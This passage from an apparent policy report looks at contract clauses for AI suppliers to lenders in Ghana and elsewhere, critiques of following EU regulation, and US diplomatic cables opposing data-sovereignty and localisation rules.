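| Test results | Show how well the model judges Ghanaian applicants and handles Twi | European model clauses, which require documentation and accuracy |
| Incident notice | Give the Bank of Ghana time to act | Indian central bank's rules; the US government's AI clause, with 72 hours for a material breach |
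| Audit | Let an inspector check records at the supplier | European model clauses; Indian central bank's rules |
| Local courts | Make a claim affordable | The EU's standard clauses for data transfers |
| Notice and help on leaving | Give time to test a replacement | EU rules for financial firms; India's rules for government cloud purchases |

The Bank of Ghana began licensing digital lenders in late 2025, so it could add such conditions to its licences. It would do best to copy wording that suppliers have already accepted elsewhere. Microsoft and Amazon have contract additions for regulated financial customers, and extending one to Ghana costs them little. A new clause written by Ghana would need negotiation, which suppliers may not think worthwhile for a small market. A lender whose supplier refused would still have to meet the duties, and might need to use a different product.

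Governments differ greatly in their bargaining power. Israel and the United States could dictate terms to their suppliers. India can insist on its terms because so many banks depend on its central bank's approval. A ministry in a small state has its best chance of getting the terms it wants when it buys jointly with others or when two suppliers want the contract.

No contract wording protects a buyer completely against an order like the one of 12 June, because a supplier will obey its home government and rely on the exception for legal prohibitions. A clause can still make the supplier keep an older model running, hand over the customer's data and pay part of the cost of switching. India's standard terms for government cloud contracts take this approach, and bar the supplier from deleting data for up to 45 days after the contract ends unless the department approves.

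### The case against copying Europe

Bhatti (2026), in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, argues that poorer countries should stop using EU law as the model for their own legislation. She writes for the Center for Data Innovation, which is affiliated with ITIF and shares its scepticism about EU tech rules. In her view, the EU coerces other states by offering market access. Its main instrument is the *adequacy decision*, which spares a country's companies from having to use standard contractual clauses.

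Bhatti cites a study which found that digital trade rose by up to 14 per cent in countries with an EU adequacy decision. But of the 16 decisions in operation, she counted only two for Global South countries, Argentina and Uruguay. India, Kenya, Brazil and South Africa had all adopted GDPR-style laws without getting one, although the EU had supported Kenya's bill and later presented it as a model. The Commission adopted a decision for Brazil in late January 2026, just after Bhatti's paper came out. Japan had to accept extra rules to get its decision, but those rules protect only data that comes from the EU, so data collected from customers in Japan does not get the same safeguards.

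Her economic evidence is weaker. She cites estimates that tighter limits on data flows cut gross output by 9.1 per cent in South Africa and 7.8 per cent in Indonesia between 2013 and 2018. But the GDPR applied only from May 2018, South Africa's privacy law took effect mainly in 2020, and Indonesia passed its own in 2022, so these figures don't measure the cost of laws copied from the GDPR. She also describes the GDPR as requiring data localisation, but it restricts transfers and doesn't require companies to keep data in Europe. Her evidence on Kenya, which had strong growth in technology start-ups before its 2019 law, leaves out the other influences on venture capital after that year.

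Bhatti's point about capacity is stronger. A regulator needs lawyers and engineers whom a poor country could employ elsewhere, and a long statute that nobody applies can be worse than a short, enforced one. She recommends that countries adopt flexible rules that fit local needs and cooperate regionally to shape them.

Civil society groups from the same countries also want regional cooperation, but with much firmer law. *AI Governance from the South* (Shobhit S. and Sanjay, 2026) reports on a meeting held on 18 February alongside the AI summit in New Delhi, whose organisers included Research ICT Africa and Latin America's Derechos Digitales. Participants objected that voluntary standards and "ethics-by-design" had become substitutes for enforceable law, a broader form of the worry that contract rules displace local law. They asked for *baselines*, which are binding conditions on labour, ecology,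 public accountability and the sharing of value that apply throughout the making and use of AI. *Redlines* would cover banned uses and any system that breached a baseline.

One of the brief's baselines is that states must keep the ability to shape access to essential digital infrastructure and its terms of use. The brief warns that dependence on a few suppliers weakens a state's power to attach conditions to its purchases. It also calls for competition rules against exclusive deals and lock-in. A buyer with only one realistic supplier would benefit more from those rules than from another safety clause.

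The two sides disagree less about EU regulation than it first appears. Shobhit S. and Sanjay do not ask governments to copy the AI Act, and they criticise an approach that lists risky uses but does not address who owns the infrastructure. The two sides disagree over whether a poor country loses more by regulating suppliers too heavily or by having no leverage over them. For loans, Kenya's record offers a modest answer, since even without full European-style regulation, a licence and a few fines changed which apps people could download. Baselines on computing power would require far more enforcement than most importing states could manage alone, because the chips, data centres and labs are mostly elsewhere.

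### Washington lobbies against the rules

In 2026, American diplomats argued against some of the laws that importing countries might write. Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent them at least three cables on the subject, all of which Reuters saw.

| Cable | What diplomats should oppose | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| 18 February | Laws that keep data in a country or limit its transfer | They raise costs, limit AI and cloud services, and enable censorship |
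| 16 July | "Digital sovereignty" and "AI sovereignty" | The United States has no "kill switch", and rival AI systems waste time and money |
| 23 November | Rules that shut American companies out of public contracts over access to data | American law on data access differs from China's |

CP24's *U.S. orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives* (2026) reports that the February cable cited the GDPR as an example of "unnecessarily burdensome" rules. The cable told diplomats to track new proposals and to promote a forum on cross-border privacy rules that the United States, Japan, Mexico and others had set up in 2022. Washington was therefore offering an alternative to the European model as well as opposing it. It also had a fair argument against localisation laws, since some governments use them to access their own citizens' data.

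In July, two weeks after the controls on Anthropic's models had ended, Rubio wrote a cable telling US diplomats to say "There is no government 'magic button'," as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back*. European politicians and officials in Seoul had just watched the June shutdown. In late August Ha Jung-woo, a senior official on South Korea's national AI council, warned that export controls on the best models could return at any time, according to Nam (2026), in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*. He said the country must keep building its own models, the kind of project American diplomats had been told to call a waste.

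The November cable defends the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that lets American authorities demand records from companies under US jurisdiction, even if the records are stored abroad. A supplier can ask a court to cancel some demands that conflict with another country's law. International Business Times' *The U.S.'s Reach Into Foreign Data is Facing Pushback* (2026) reports that diplomats have until 19 December to raise the matter with foreign officials.

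EconoTimes' *Reuters* (2026) lists the cable's targets: France's SecNumCloud certificate, the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, and debates in Malaysia. SecNumCloud requires a provider to protect data from legal demands from outside the EU. The French market is large enough for suppliers to adapt. Google, for example, uses S3NS, a company controlled by the French defence group Thales, to serve customers there who need the certificate. The proposed EU act would give public buyers tools to reduce their dependence on foreign clouds, and the member states aim to adopt it in late 2027.

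Malaysia has less room to manoeuvre because it also needs American licences for advanced chips under the Commerce Department's November rule, so a dispute over cloud contracts could affect its hardware supply. No public evidence shows that Washington has linked the two, but Malaysian officials would be unwise to ignore the possibility.

American pressure affects some of the clauses a ministry might want more than others. Test results, incident reports and audits are not on any of the lists in the reported cables, and Washington demands some of them itself. A rule that keeps records in Ghana, or admits only suppliers beyond the reach of American courts, would conflict with the February and November instructions. A government that wanted to protect borrowers could avoid that conflict by starting with human review and audits, but this would not settle who else can read the loan files.
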